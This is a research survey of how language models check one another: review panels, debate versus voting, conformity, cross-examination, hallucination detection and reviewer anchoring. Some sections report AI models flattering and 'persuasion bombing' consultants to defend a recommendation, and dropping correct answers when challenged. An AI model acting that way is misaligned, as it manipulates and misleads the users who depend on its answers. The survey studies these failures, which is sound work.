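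Human reviewers can also be wrong, and the study measures agreement with them, not the quality of the papers. Its main count of omissions excludes weaknesses that only the models noticed. Such weaknesses may be common. According to an abstract on OpenTrain, another comparison found that 26% of issues were raised only by AI reviewers. It also found much more overlap among AI reviewers than among human ones, at 21% compared with 3%.

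*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a study of judging in which the votes of nine models from seven families were worth about two independent votes. It also cites a trial in which 221 reviewers for a medical journal found, on average, only two of the eight weaknesses that researchers inserted into a manuscript. A single human reviewer therefore doesn't set a high standard. The human panels in Wei and colleagues' study had the advantage that their members made more varied errors.

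Panels of models do better when someone combines all their findings instead of averaging scores or counting votes. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through leading models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30, but together the systems caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper.

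*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open-source models, includes a similar test on 200 mathematical papers with 717 known issues. Eleven models together found 645 of the issues, or 90%, but only 32 appeared in every model's findings. A rule that kept only unanimous findings would have discarded the other 613 real issues.

These panels covered far more than the eight reviewers in Wei and colleagues' study, perhaps because planted errors and mathematical slips have definite answers, while a conference reviewer may complain about a paper's originality or importance. Someone must still separate the real issues in a combined list from the false alarms, which Litvak did not count.

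### How a group discussion works

*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested group discussion among several copies of one model. The copies usually settled on one answer after a few rounds.

One of their examples concerns a treasure chest with 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One copy calculated 140 rubies and 280 emeralds and correctly totaled 595 gems. The other set up the problem incorrectly and got 225. After reading the correct solution, it accepted the 140 rubies but miscounted the emeralds and got 560. In the next round, it wrote that it agreed with 595. It never identified its mistake with the emeralds, so the exchange doesn't show whether it had found the error or deferred to the other copy.

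Du and colleagues tested three copies of a ChatGPT model over two rounds of discussion. On arithmetic problems, discussion reached 81.8% accuracy, compared with 67.0% for a single copy and 69.0% for a majority vote. On school mathematics, discussion reached 85.0%, compared with 77.0% for a single copy and 81.0% for a vote, though the margins of error for discussion and voting overlapped. In some cases every copy started with a wrong answer and the group still ended with the right one, which a vote on the first answers could not have achieved.

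Unlike voting, discussion gave each copy another attempt at the question, which could explain some of the improvement. Du and colleagues also noticed that the models were rather "agreeable", perhaps because of how developers had trained them. Instructions that made the copies more stubborn led to longer discussions and better answers.

### Why discussion may add nothing to a vote

Later tests favoured voting. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared voting with discussion on seven sets of questions, using five copies of each of two small models. With Qwen2.5-7B, a single copy got an average of 72.1% of questions right, the best form of discussion 73.8%, and a vote on the first answers 76.9%. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 62.0%, 69.9% and 72.4%.

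The averages for Qwen depend heavily on arithmetic, where the vote scored 99% and the forms of discussion scored between 43% and 84%. On the other six sets, a two-round discussion in which every copy read all the others averaged 73.4%, and the vote averaged 73.2%. For Llama, the vote still led by about 2.5 points with arithmetic excluded. A larger Qwen model, tested on school mathematics, scored 75.7% alone, up to 94.0% with discussion and 94.3% with a vote. Having several answers clearly helped in these tests, but letting the copies read one another's answers added little and lowered scores on arithmetic.

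Choi and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation. They represent a model's opinion as a set of weights, one for each possible answer. If the right answer has weight *a* and all the weights add up to *A*, the model gives the right answer with probability *p* = *a*/*A*. When the model reads *n* answers from the group, it adds 1 to the weight of an answer each time that answer appears. If the members of the group are right with average probability *p*, the model can expect *np* of those answers to be right. Its expected new probability of being right is then

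(*a* + *np*) / (*A* + *n*) = (*pA* + *np*) / (*A* + *n*) = *p*

The expected probability has not moved. Mathematicians call a process with this property a martingale.

For example, suppose a model gives the right answer a weight of 3 out of 5, so it is right 60% of the time. It then reads five answers. On average, three of them will be right, which brings the weight to 6 out of 10, still 60%. If four are right, the figure rises to 70%, and if only two are right, it falls to 50%. These gains and losses cancel out on average.

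A majority vote, by contrast, is more accurate than the individual models when they err independently. If five such models each have a 60% chance of answering a two-option question correctly, the majority is right about 68% of the time. After one round of discussion under the same assumptions, each model is still right 60% of the time on average, but the majority is right only about 67% of the time. The models have all read the same five answers, so their errors coincide more often and the vote corrects fewer of them.

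The result rests on the strong assumption that models count each other's answers and ignore the quality of the reasoning behind them. If models can recognise a sound argument, the right answer will gain support on average and the theorem no longer applies. The theorem also requires a model's neighbours to be as likely to be right as the model itself, although Choi and colleagues extend the argument to a measure of the whole group's belief when members differ. In their experiments, the average accuracy of the copies stayed nearly flat from round to round, as the theory predicts.

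### Answers that change without a discussion

A model may change its answer just because it is asked again. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested how often this happens by putting 4,900 multiple-choice questions to five copies of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The copies disagreed on about a fifth of the questions. Each copy then answered those questions again under three separate conditions: with only its own first answer to reconsider, with the others' answers as well, and with the others' answers and reasoning.

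| What each copy saw before answering again | Answers changed (disputed questions) | Individual accuracy (disputed questions) | Accuracy of the vote (all questions) | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No second attempt | – | 36.9% | 76.2% | 3,500 |
| Its own first answer | 37.0% | 42.2% | 77.35% | 4,469 |
| The others' answers too | 46.9% | 44.5% | 77.2% | 4,522 |
| The others' answers and reasoning | 50.6% | 45.9% | 77.35% | 7,019 |

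The copies changed 37% of their answers when they reconsidered alone. A study without this control would have attributed those changes to the discussion. Of the answers that copies kept when reconsidering alone, 29% switched to another copy's answer once the copies could see what the others had chosen. Of these 960 switches, 349 went from wrong to right, 295 from right to wrong, and 316 from one wrong answer to another.

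Discussion thus raised the accuracy of individual copies by more than reconsideration did, but it did not make the vote more accurate. Both can happen because if three copies out of five are right and the other two join them, individual accuracy rises from 60% to 100%, but the vote was already right. Compared with separate reconsideration, full discussion corrected the group's answer on 107 questions and made it wrong on another 107. It also used 57% more tokens, the words and parts of words that a model reads and writes.

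The rate differs between models. On the test that gave 37%, it was 12% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 74% for Qwen3-Plus. It also depends on the request. On a different set of questions, GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers when Hao and colleagues neutrally asked it to answer again, but 16.7% when they told it to reconsider. A challenger may therefore get a new answer just by expressing doubt, without having found a fault.

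### Conformity

A group can agree because one member found an error or because its members followed one another. Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, tried to distinguish these causes using three small open models. In each test, three copies of one model spent three rounds either discussing a question or reconsidering it separately.

Discussion improved on the first vote by about 1.2 percentage points for Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-E4B. For Llama-3.1-8B, the gain of 0.5 points could have been chance. Discussion more consistently increased unanimous wrong answers, which were more common than after separate reconsideration by 3.1 points for Qwen, 3.6 for Gemma and 7.4 for Llama. When a group started with a 2–1 split and ended unanimous, it settled on the original majority's answer 73% to 83% of the time.

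Batra and colleagues also interrupted the copies right after they had read the others' messages and made them answer before writing any reasoning. In cases where a copy would go on to change its answer, Qwen already gave the new answer at that point 65% of the time in discussion, compared with 22% when it reconsidered alone. For Llama, the figures were 52% and 35%. In many of these cases, the copy wrote its reasoning after making the choice the reasoning appeared to support, so a reader of the discussion could easily mistake deference for analysis.

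The others' arguments still mattered. In Qwen, the reasoning in a message shifted the balance between two answers about twice as much as the bare answer did. All three models also gave more weight to a source with a strong record on similar questions than to one with a poor record, and the record mattered more than whether the researchers described the source as a professor or a member of the public. A professor with a poor record had less influence than a source with no description at all. The models also gave the same text more weight when it was labeled as their own earlier answer.

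Other models keep their answers and change only what they say about each other's answers. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) gave 50 questions of political and social opinion to committees of two or three models, including several versions of GPT-5.6. Qian instructed the models to be friendly, neutral or hostile on each turn. Models reported strong agreement in 71% to 96% of their replies under friendly instructions, depending on the committee, and in 10% to 19% under hostile ones. Yet each model's last choice was the same as its first in 92% to 97% of cases.

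This looks like the opposite of Hao and colleagues' result, in which more than a third of answers changed without any discussion, but differences between the two experiments could explain it. Hao and colleagues counted changes only on questions where the copies had disagreed, which are the questions where a model is most likely to change its answer. Qian used newer models and questions with no right answer, so nobody could show a model that it was mistaken. The stability of Qian's committees therefore doesn't show that they would resist a wrong argument about a fact, or accept a right one.

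### When discussion helps

Group discussion is most likely to help when at least one member already has the right answer. In Hao and colleagues' main test, copies of a model that started out wrong and had a right answer available switched to it more often than copies that started out right switched to a wrong one. The difference was 8.75 percentage points after the researchers adjusted for how many other copies supported each side. But about half of the copies that were wrong and stayed wrong when they reconsidered alone had no right answer in the group to adopt.

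A lone correct member has limited influence. Hao and colleagues constructed groups in which they controlled how many of the four other answers were right, and then measured the accuracy of the copy that read them:

| Right answers among the four others | Accuracy of the reader |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5.6% |
| 1 | 14.0% |
| 2 | 61.2% |
| 3 | 89.2% |

The large jump comes when the majority no longer opposes the right answer. To give a correct minority proper weight, a discussion would need a way to make the majority respond to what the minority found. In the cleaning contract example, the two models that overlooked the amendment would have to respond to the one that read it.

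Choi and colleagues tested how much such protection could help. Under one rule, a copy that gave the right answer at any point kept it for the rest of the discussion. After five rounds, this raised Qwen's average score from 70.8% to 82.9%, compared with 76.9% for a simple vote. The rule can't be used in practice, because applying it requires knowing the right answer in advance.

They also tried two rules that anyone could apply. Under one, a copy kept its answer if it matched the majority's. Under the other, a copy adopted the majority's answer 30% of the time. Both rules raised the average score above that of ordinary discussion, to about 75% or 76% after five rounds, but neither beat the vote. Both protect the majority's answer whether it is right or wrong, so they don't help a single model that has noticed the amendment.

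Greater variety within the group has had mixed results. When Choi and colleagues gave copies of Qwen different roles, such as doctor and psychologist, discussion of medical questions scored up to 84.2%, compared with 82.4% for a vote. With another set of roles on school mathematics, discussion scored at most 89.0%, compared with 93.7% for a vote. Qian's mixed-family committees expressed more disagreement than committees of identical models. Under hostile instructions in two-member debates, they reported leaning towards disagreement in 43.7% of replies, compared with 12.0% for identical models, but they changed their choices about as rarely. Using more diverse models also failed to fix Wei and colleagues' review panels. A mixed group may be more likely to include a model with the right answer, but it still needs a procedure that lets a good objection prevail.

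### What agreement is worth after a discussion

Suppose three models are each right 80% of the time on questions with two options, and their errors are independent. All three are right on 51.2% of questions and all three are wrong on 0.8%, so a unanimous answer is 64 times as likely to be right as wrong. Now suppose two of them always copy the third. They are unanimous on every question and right 80% of the time, so their answer is only 4 times as likely to be right as wrong. A user who sees three matching answers can't tell whether the models answered independently or two copied the third.

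Real discussions can come close to the group that copies. Batra and colleagues estimate how many independent voters three models are worth with the formula

effective voters = 3 / (1 + 2ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between one model's being right and another's. With no correlation, three models count as three voters, and with perfect correlation they count as one. After twelve rounds of discussion on questions that had initially divided the group, the three copies were worth between 1.02 and 1.07 voters. Copies that had reconsidered separately for twelve rounds were still worth between 1.70 and 2.10. By then, 94% to 99% of the discussion groups were unanimous, compared with about 36% of the groups that had not communicated.

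These figures come from copies of small models, and groups of larger or more varied models may stay more independent. Users still lose information if they see only a group's final answers. They can recover some of it by keeping the answers the models gave before reading each other's, along with any objection that changed a model's answer. For example, if an objection cites the last page of a contract, users can check that page regardless of how many models agree with the objection.

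## Experiments in which one model questions another

*LM vs LM* (Cohen, Hamri and colleagues, 2023) describes the first direct attempt to have one language model question another about a single answer and look for errors in it. A vote or a group discussion instead treats an answer as one of several.

### How the first experiment worked

The answerer receives a factual question and states its answer as a claim. The examiner reads the claim and writes questions about it, which a program passes to the answerer one at a time. After reading the replies, the examiner may ask follow-up questions, for up to five turns. The examiner itself then rules the claim correct or incorrect. Neither model can look anything up.

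OpenAI's GPT-3 and ChatGPT each examined claims made by another copy of the same model. ChatGPT also examined claims made by LLaMA-7B, a small model from Meta. The examiners asked six or seven questions on average.

In one transcript, GPT-3 claims that Igor Stravinsky was a Croatian composer born in Zagreb. The examiner asks where Stravinsky was born, and the answerer replies that it was Oranienbaum, in Russia. The examiner then asks about his parents' nationality, and the answerer says both were Russian. The examiner rules the claim incorrect, based on information that the answerer already had and gave when asked directly.

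Cohen and colleagues took 1,000 questions from each of four benchmarks. LAMA consists of simple facts, TriviaQA of trivia, Natural Questions (NQ) of questions that real users had asked, and PopQA of facts about people and things, many of them obscure. The researchers compared cross-examination with simpler checks, such as asking the model whether it was sure or telling it in advance to say "I don't know" when unsure. These are the results for ChatGPT examining itself, with precision first and recall second:

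| Benchmark | Claims that were false | "Are you sure?" | "I don't know" allowed | Cross-examination (majority of three) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMA | 19.1% | 82.3% / 25.2% | 49.1% / 52.4% | 86.6% / 75.8% |
| TriviaQA | 22.8% | 79.9% / 17.9% | 48.7% / 66.5% | 84.5% / 80.8% |
| NQ | 46.7% | 85.2% / 29.1% | 62.5% / 60.7% | 82.3% / 76.1% |
| PopQA | 54.4% | 78.4% / 35.7% | 70.0% / 61.1% | 87.0% / 84.0% |

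ChatGPT rarely said it was unsure of a claim, but when it did, the claim was usually wrong. Cross-examination detected errors with about the same precision and found far more of them. On PopQA, 46% of all ChatGPT's claims were correct, compared with about 82% of those that passed cross-examination.

These scores are only of historical interest because the models are long out of date. They also depend on how often the answerer was wrong. LLaMA-7B got 75.1% of the PopQA questions wrong, so an examiner that rejected every claim would have classified 75.1% of them correctly. ChatGPT's examinations classified about 75.3% correctly, based on the published precision and recall. The examinations raised the share of correct claims among those accepted, but only from 25% to about 50%.

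Inconclusive examinations also affected the scores. When ChatGPT examined itself, 14.8% of the examinations ended without a clear ruling, and the researchers counted these as rejections. ChatGPT rejected only about a third of its claims overall, so a good part of those rejections may have been inconclusive examinations.

Follow-up questions, which distinguish an examination from a questionnaire, seem to have added little. Cohen and colleagues report that removing them lowered GPT-3's F1 on NQ from 78.0 to 68.3, but 78.0 is the score for a majority of three examinations. A single examination with follow-ups scored 68.5. The three examinations differed because the examiner chose different follow-ups each time, so the version without follow-ups is better compared with a single examination. On that comparison, follow-ups added 0.2 to 3.9 points across the four benchmarks, while repeating the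 whole examination and taking a majority added 4 to 10.

### Does a false claim contradict itself?

The method assumes that a false claim will contradict other things the model says. That is plausible when the model has the right information but failed to use it, as with Stravinsky. In a second test that supports this, the researchers told GPT-3 and ChatGPT to write wrong answers on purpose and then examined them. With a majority of three, the examiners rejected between 76% and 99% of these claims. A model that can write a wrong answer on request often knows the right one, so this test was easier than catching a sincere mistake.

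ChatGPT's claim that an octahedron has eight vertices, or corners, was a sincere mistake, since the correct number is six. Under questioning, ChatGPT repeated the error consistently and also gave the shape eight faces and 12 edges, and the examiner accepted the claim. These numbers were enough to expose the error, because the vertices minus the edges plus the faces of any convex polyhedron must equal 2, and here they come to 8 − 12 + 8 = 4. The examiner needed this rule, which ChatGPT had not stated, but either lacked it or did not use it.

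The opposite failure occurs when the claim is true and the model later contradicts it. GPT-3 correctly claimed that Cristiano Ronaldo joined Manchester United in 2003. When asked which club he joined that year, it answered Sporting CP, his previous club. When asked for proof, it answered that Sporting had released official documents confirming the transfer. The examiner rejected the true claim. In another examination, GPT-3 correctly claimed that the Statue of Freedom stands on top of the US Capitol, but under questioning called it the Statue of Liberty. The examiner again accepted the later statement over the original claim.

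A contradiction shows that at least one of two statements is wrong, but not which one. Cohen and colleagues' examiners had no outside source to check this against, and a wrong reply could mislead them as easily as a false claim. When the researchers read 96 examinations, they found wrong replies in about 80% of those where the examiner accepted a false claim and in 45% of those where it rejected a true one.

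### Methods that question the text or compare answers

Later methods keep the idea of consistency but mostly do without the answerer's replies. One of them asks a model the same question several times. A second model groups the answers by meaning, as Scientific American's *Can One Chatbot Catch Another’s Lies?* explains, and widely scattered answers suggest that the first model is guessing. Researchers at Oxford and elsewhere measure the scatter with semantic entropy. In its simplest form, if a share *p* of the answers falls into each group, then

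semantic entropy = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

If three of four answers place the Eiffel Tower in Paris and one places it in Rome, the entropy is 0.81. If all four give the same city, the entropy is 0, even if that city is Rome. The method therefore suits arbitrary errors, not those a model has learned from faulty training data.

Other models may not share the first model's error. *Zero-knowledge LLM hallucination detection and mitigation through fine-grained cross-model consistency* (Goel, Schwartz and Qi, 2025) describes a method that puts reworded versions of a question to several models and checks each sentence of the original answer against their responses. A judge model marks each sentence as supported, contradicted or neither. In one example, a short biography wrongly stated that the computer scientist Leslie Lamport took his doctorate at Berkeley rather than Brandeis. The method flagged that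 sentence and none of the other ten.

On 847 answers that people had already checked, this method identified answers containing an error with 83.8% precision and 53.2% recall, for an F1 of 65.1. Taking all the comparison answers from one model lowered F1 only to 62.0, while using a different judge to compare the answers raised it to 76.3. In this test, the choice of judge mattered more than the variety of the answers. Checking with ten comparison answers cost 36 times as much as writing the original answer but took only 1.7 times as long, because the models could run in parallel.

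Goel and colleagues also used the results to correct answers to difficult science questions, but the model that judged the corrected responses looks unreliable. After correction, 76.8% of Llama 4 Maverick's answers chose the right option, yet the judge, which had access to explanations of the right answers, rated 90.9% of the full responses as accurate. Unless the program that read off the chosen options made many mistakes, the judge must have rated at least 14 of every 100 responses as accurate even though they chose the wrong option. The researchers acknowledge that models may repeat the same false statement and so make it look reliable. The earlier comparison of model errors found that this happens between different models too.

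The *Cross-Examination Framework* has a courtroom name but no witness. Raha, Christophe and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Examination Framework*, use it to check whether a translation, summary or medical note is true to its source. A model writes ten questions from the source and ten from the new text, all with "yes" as the right answer. It then answers each set from the other text, with "yes", "no" or "I don't know". Three scores follow:

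- Coverage falls when the new text cannot answer a question from the source, which suggests an omission.
- Conformity falls when the new text answers "no" to such a question, which suggests a contradiction.
- Consistency falls when the source cannot answer a question from the new text, which suggests an invention.

For the cleaning contract, one question generated from the contract might be "Is the notice period 90 days?" The answer is yes according to the contract and no according to the report, so the conformity score falls. But with only ten questions about a long contract, the notice period might not come up. The scores also depend on which document a question is generated from. If the question "Is the notice period 30 days?" were generated from the report, the answer according to the contract would be no, but by the published formulas none of the three scores would change.

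Raha and colleagues tested the questions that a model wrote about a document. When the model used the same document to re-answer questions it had written to have the answer "yes", it answered "yes" again to 99.4% of 6,141. When they also let it write questions that could not be answered from the document, only 22.3% of 1,021 were actually unanswerable. The model could reliably ask about what a text contains, but not about what it leaves out. A challenger needs to ask about what is left out when an answer is wrong because its author overlooked something.

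The framework's complaints matched 78.4% of the 852 errors of meaning that experts had marked in Japanese translations, and 65.7% of 449 factual errors in news summaries. The framework caught 86% of errors about who or what a summary was describing, but only 34% of those where a word such as "he" referred to the wrong person. These figures are a kind of recall, so they don't measure how many complaints concerned no error. The questions became unreliable in less widely used languages. The average disagreement rate between models was 19.2% for translations into Tigrinya, compared with 2.5% for Japanese.

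| Method | What the models do | Does the answerer face questions about its claim? |
|---|---|---|
| *LM vs LM* (2023) | An examiner questions the author of a claim and rules on it | Yes |
| Semantic entropy | One model answers the same question repeatedly | No, it only answers afresh |
| Cross-model consistency (2025) | Several models answer separately, and a judge compares sentences | No |
| *Cross-Examination Framework* (2026) | A model questions the source and the new text | No |

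Only the first of these lets the answering model explain an apparent conflict. The others avoid the problem this creates, which is that a model may reply differently because it is being challenged.

### When the answerer gives in

In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) asked two very small models trivia questions and then challenged their answers in one of four scripted styles. Qwen2.5-1.5B replaced a correct answer with a wrong one in 41.8% of cases, and Llama-3.2-1B did so in 43.1%. The challenges led the models to correct only about 13% of their wrong answers.

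The effect on accuracy depends on how often the model was right to begin with. If *p* is its initial accuracy, *c* the share of right answers it drops and *r* the share of wrong answers it repairs, then

change in accuracy = (1 − *p*)*r* − *pc*

If a model is right 80% of the time, with *c* at 42% and *r* at 13%, challenging 100 of its answers changes about 34 from right to wrong and 3 from wrong to right, leaving 49 correct. With the same *c* and *r*, challenging every answer would help only if the model started out right less than about 24% of the time.

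Larger models do better, but not well enough for a challenger to ignore the problem. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), asking "Are you sure?" changed 4% to 11% of answers, and asserting something false changed 15% to 34%. False assertions turned 13% to 27.5% of judgments from right to wrong across models, including 18% for o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025. *Conduct Under Pressure* (2026) compares sixty models in nine scenes where a user pushes against the model's position. Newer models held firm more often, which is good only when the model is right. In some scenes the model has to refuse a request, so those scenes do not show how well it would defend a fact.

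No wording of a challenge is neutral for every model. Aamir and Bin Adil found that different kinds of pressure worked on the two models they tested. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) describes a follow-up with eight models. Four of them were tested with reworded challenges, and a similar difference between types of pressure persisted in three. In the fourth, the small Llama model, the earlier result had depended on the exact wording.

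Even counting the capitulations is difficult. Aamir and Bin Adil report that a program that searched each reply for the words of the right answer missed many capitulations, underestimating the rate by 18 to 24 percentage points. A model often repeats an answer while withdrawing it, and such a program would count that as standing firm. An automatic judge in a cross-examination could make the same mistake.

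### When the answerer argues back

In *GenAI as a Power Persuader*, by Steven Randazzo, Kate Kellogg, Hila Lifshitz and three colleagues at Harvard, MIT and Warwick, a model answered criticism with "persuasion bombing". Axios describes the study, without naming the paper, in *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever*. According to Walsh, in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, 72 employees of Boston Consulting Group used GPT-4 to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts and classified the model's replies whenever a consultant tried to check its work.

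GPT-4 first gave more statistics to support its recommendation. If the consultant persisted, it apologised, flattered them and promised to try harder, but did not change its conclusion. After further questions, it used a wider mix of appeals to its own credibility, to logic and to its rapport with the user. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* adds that the volume of unrequested data could overwhelm users and lead them to override their own expert judgment.

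The accounts differ on the number of consultants. *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) gives 244, while Walsh describes 72 who tried to check the output. The 72 may be a subset of the 244, but neither account explains the difference.

The education commentator Stephen Downes objects that the model dates from 2023 and that the task may have had no correct answer. He notes that a student might also defend a business recommendation against a professor. The second objection matters more here because, if nobody can say whether GPT-4's choice of brand was wrong, its refusal to change that choice could have been either stubbornness or sound judgment. The study is better evidence about how GPT-4 replied, since a model that answers a request for justification with flattery has failed to justify its conclusion, whether or not the conclusion is right.

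These findings are compatible with the measurements of capitulation. A model can replace a trivia answer in one line, but it can indefinitely extend the pages of analysis behind a recommendation. It may apologize whether or not it changes its conclusion, so a judge should compare the conclusion before and after the challenge and give little weight to the tone.

A reply helps the judge only if a model with a right answer tends to reply differently from a model with a wrong one. The judge therefore learns little from an answerer that defends everything or from one that always gives in. Each further question also produces new statements that someone has to check.

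### Remedies that researchers have tried

Letting the answerer write a longer reply may help with capitulation. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) had models answer four-option questions, face a challenge that contained no information, and write a reply before choosing again. The challenge did net harm or net good depending on how long a reply they could write. When the researchers cut replies short, the model's internal activity before the challenge partly predicted which right answers it would drop. With full replies, this prediction was no better than one based on the model's confidence alone. Many earlier tests allowed a short reply or none, so they may have overstated the harm of questioning. But a longer reply also leaves more room for the kind of rhetoric the consultants met. A cross-examination could let the answerer write at length and show the judge only its final statement and the evidence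 it cites, but that combination remains a proposal.

The questioner can also ask its questions in separate sessions. If nothing in a session shows that its claim is being challenged, the answerer has no reason to give in or to defend it. In *LM vs LM*, by contrast, the prompt stated that the questions concerned the answerer's own claim, and later prompts included the earlier replies. Cohen and colleagues' three repeated examinations come close to separate sessions, as do the separate answers used in semantic entropy and in Goel and colleagues' method. The repeated examinations improved the results, but these experiments all changed the amount of evidence as well as the setting. A direct test would ask the same model identical questions in one continuing conversation and in fresh ones. Nobody appears to have published such a test.

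However, fresh sessions would make it harder to hold the answerer to its earlier replies, as the challenger does in the cleaning case. A practical compromise is to collect the plain facts separately, then confront the answerer once with any conflict.

Walsh passes on advice from the study of consultants: check facts outside the chat, ask the model for neutral and academic replies, and have other models criticise its output. The first avoids the problem, since pressure does not change the wording of a contract. The study did not test any of these suggestions.

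### Recognising an evasive reply

A judge must also notice when a reply avoids the question. Zheng, Li and Beaver (2026), in *Strategic Dialogue Assessment*, tested this skill on transcripts of human witnesses in three American criminal trials, including those of O.J. Simpson and the executives of the energy company Enron. Three people with training in language or journalism, and then twelve models, labelled about 800 turns by whether each reply was relevant, clear and believable, whether it contradicted an earlier one, and whether it helped or hurt the witness's side.

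The researchers measured agreement with kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The models' average agreement with people was 0.80 on relevance, 0.52 on clarity and 0.93 on believability. Most replies in the transcripts were relevant, clear and believable, so a model could score well by rarely finding fault. On whether a reply helped or hurt the witness, the models' agreement with people was only 0.14, compared with 0.59 among the people themselves.

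In one exchange, a prosecutor asks an expert on police coercion how many courts have refused to accept him as an expert. He admits, in careful wording, that one court rejected a line of testimony for which his own would have been the foundation. In its reasoning trace, one model first labels the reply damaging, then credits the witness with limiting the damage, changes direction several more times and finally labels the reply beneficial, confusing how skillfully he answered with what he conceded.

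Reasoning models did no better overall than similar models without reasoning traces, and they were worse at judging how much a reply hurt the witness. Larger models did better than small ones. Most models also missed self-contradictions, which the examiner in *LM vs LM* looks for, but the transcripts contained few of them and human annotators often disagreed about them. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

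Narrow questions make evasion easier to detect. When the Enron witness Andrew Fastow responded to a long accusation with "Are you asking me?", he committed himself to nothing, and a judge who needed a yes or no would have seen that he gave neither. A language model may evade differently. GPT-4 gave the consultants more than they asked for, and a judge that checks only for vagueness and irrelevance could accept a reply full of precise, relevant figures that never addresses the error.

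## Experiments on what a reviewer should see

In a one-way review, the first model cannot reply. Because the exchange is so short, researchers can easily vary which model reviews, what it reads beforehand and what instructions it gets. Several groups did this in 2026, using reviewers that worked from the finished text rather than a hidden reasoning trace.

### Two ways to score a review

*Review Rarely Beats the Stronger Model* (Zhang and Shrestha, 2026) shows that the usual way of scoring a review, by how much it improves the answer, can be misleading. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, reviewed mathematical answers by Llama-3.1-8B, which is much weaker at mathematics. Review raised accuracy from 40.9% to about 74%, a gain of 33.2 percentage points. But Qwen alone got 80.6%, so anyone with access to both models would have done better to ask Qwen directly.

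The two comparisons are:

gain over the answerer = accuracy after review − accuracy of the answerer alone

gain over the stronger model = accuracy after review − accuracy of the stronger model alone

When the stronger model reviews, the gain over the answerer is the gap between the two models (39.6) plus the gain over the stronger model (−6.4), which here comes to 33.2. A large gain over the answerer may therefore mean only that the reviewer could have answered the questions itself. Zhang and Shrestha call this capability transfer, and reserve "verification" for accuracy that neither model reaches alone.

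The experiment used 48 pairs drawn from 12 open models, ranging in size from 3 to 72 billion parameters. The models in each pair reviewed each other's answers, which gave 96 combinations of reviewer and reviewed model. The questions covered mathematics (2,500), general knowledge (2,500), programming (832) and reasoning (901), and programs graded all the answers. The reviewer read the question and the full answer, with a note that the answer might be right or wrong, and then gave a final answer.

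Review beat the stronger model alone in only 9 of the 96 directions, and with so many tests, one or two of those wins may be due to chance. On average, it scored 3.1 points below the stronger model when that model did the reviewing and 1.6 points below when the weaker one did. The pairs could have gained from review, because the weaker model was right and the stronger one wrong on an average of 7.5% of all questions.

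In eight of the nine successes, a weaker model reviewed a stronger one, usually one only slightly ahead of it. These reviewers spoiled fewer right answers than similar reviewers that did harm, but contributed no more right answers of their own. Among pairs of models close in ability, on questions that only the stronger model could solve, the final answer stayed right 92% of the time where review helped and 72% where it hurt.

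### Anchoring

One question in the study was how many natural numbers below 1,000 have exactly three divisors. Only squares of primes do. For example, the divisors of 49 are 1, 7 and 49. The largest prime whose square is below 1,000 is 31, since 31² is 961 and the square of the next prime, 37, is 1,369. There are 11 primes up to 31, so the answer is 11.

Llama counted the primes "less than 31", stopped at 29 and answered 10. Qwen, working alone, answered 11. When Qwen reviewed Llama's solution, it correctly wrote that the primes had to be less than or equal to 31, but then listed them only up to 29, as Llama had, and answered 10.

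Reviewers were prone to anchoring, a tendency to follow the answer they were shown even when they would have been right alone. On questions that only the reviewer could solve alone, the final answer was right 40% of the time when the stronger model reviewed and 17% when the weaker one did. When reviewers got a question wrong that they could solve alone, they gave the answerer's wrong answer more than half the time.

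Zhang and Shrestha also had reviewers check their own answers under the same instructions, to isolate the effect of a second attempt. On the questions that only the reviewer had originally answered correctly, reviewers checking their own answers gave the correct answer again on 467 of 468 in mathematics and 449 of 493 in general knowledge. When they reviewed the other model's answers to the same questions, they gave the correct answer on 306 and 218. The second attempt therefore explains little of the loss. Models may also favour their own writing, but in both kinds of review they tended to keep whatever answer they saw.

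The Qwen3 models can reason at length before answering, but the researchers mostly turned this off. In a smaller test with it on, Qwen3-8B working alone improved from 414 to 482 correct answers out of 500, but it still scored about 3 points lower when reviewing than when working alone. It mostly stopped copying the weaker Llama, keeping 252 of the 270 correct answers that Llama had missed. When it reviewed the larger Qwen3-32B, it lost 21 of 64 such answers, 14 of them by switching to the larger model's wrong answer. Longer reasoning may protect a reviewer from a weak answerer's mistakes more than from a strong one's, though the evidence comes from one reviewer in one subject.

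The study also did not cover closed models from the leading companies, reviewers trained for the job, or long reports that a program can't grade. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested larger models with high reasoning effort on 116 programming problems. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, both since superseded, each reviewed its own programs and the other's without being able to run the code.

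| Writer | Alone | Reviewed by Claude | Reviewed by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

Claude's review raised GPT-5.5's score by 18 points, but the pair still solved two fewer problems than Claude alone, at about twice the cost. This agrees with the results for small models. When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's programs, it repaired 3 and broke 13. Anchoring can't explain that damage, since a reviewer that simply followed Claude would have left the 13 alone. GPT-5.5 was also instructed to look for inefficiencies, which may have encouraged it to rewrite working programs, and Claude had no opportunity to defend them.

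### Choosing a reviewer

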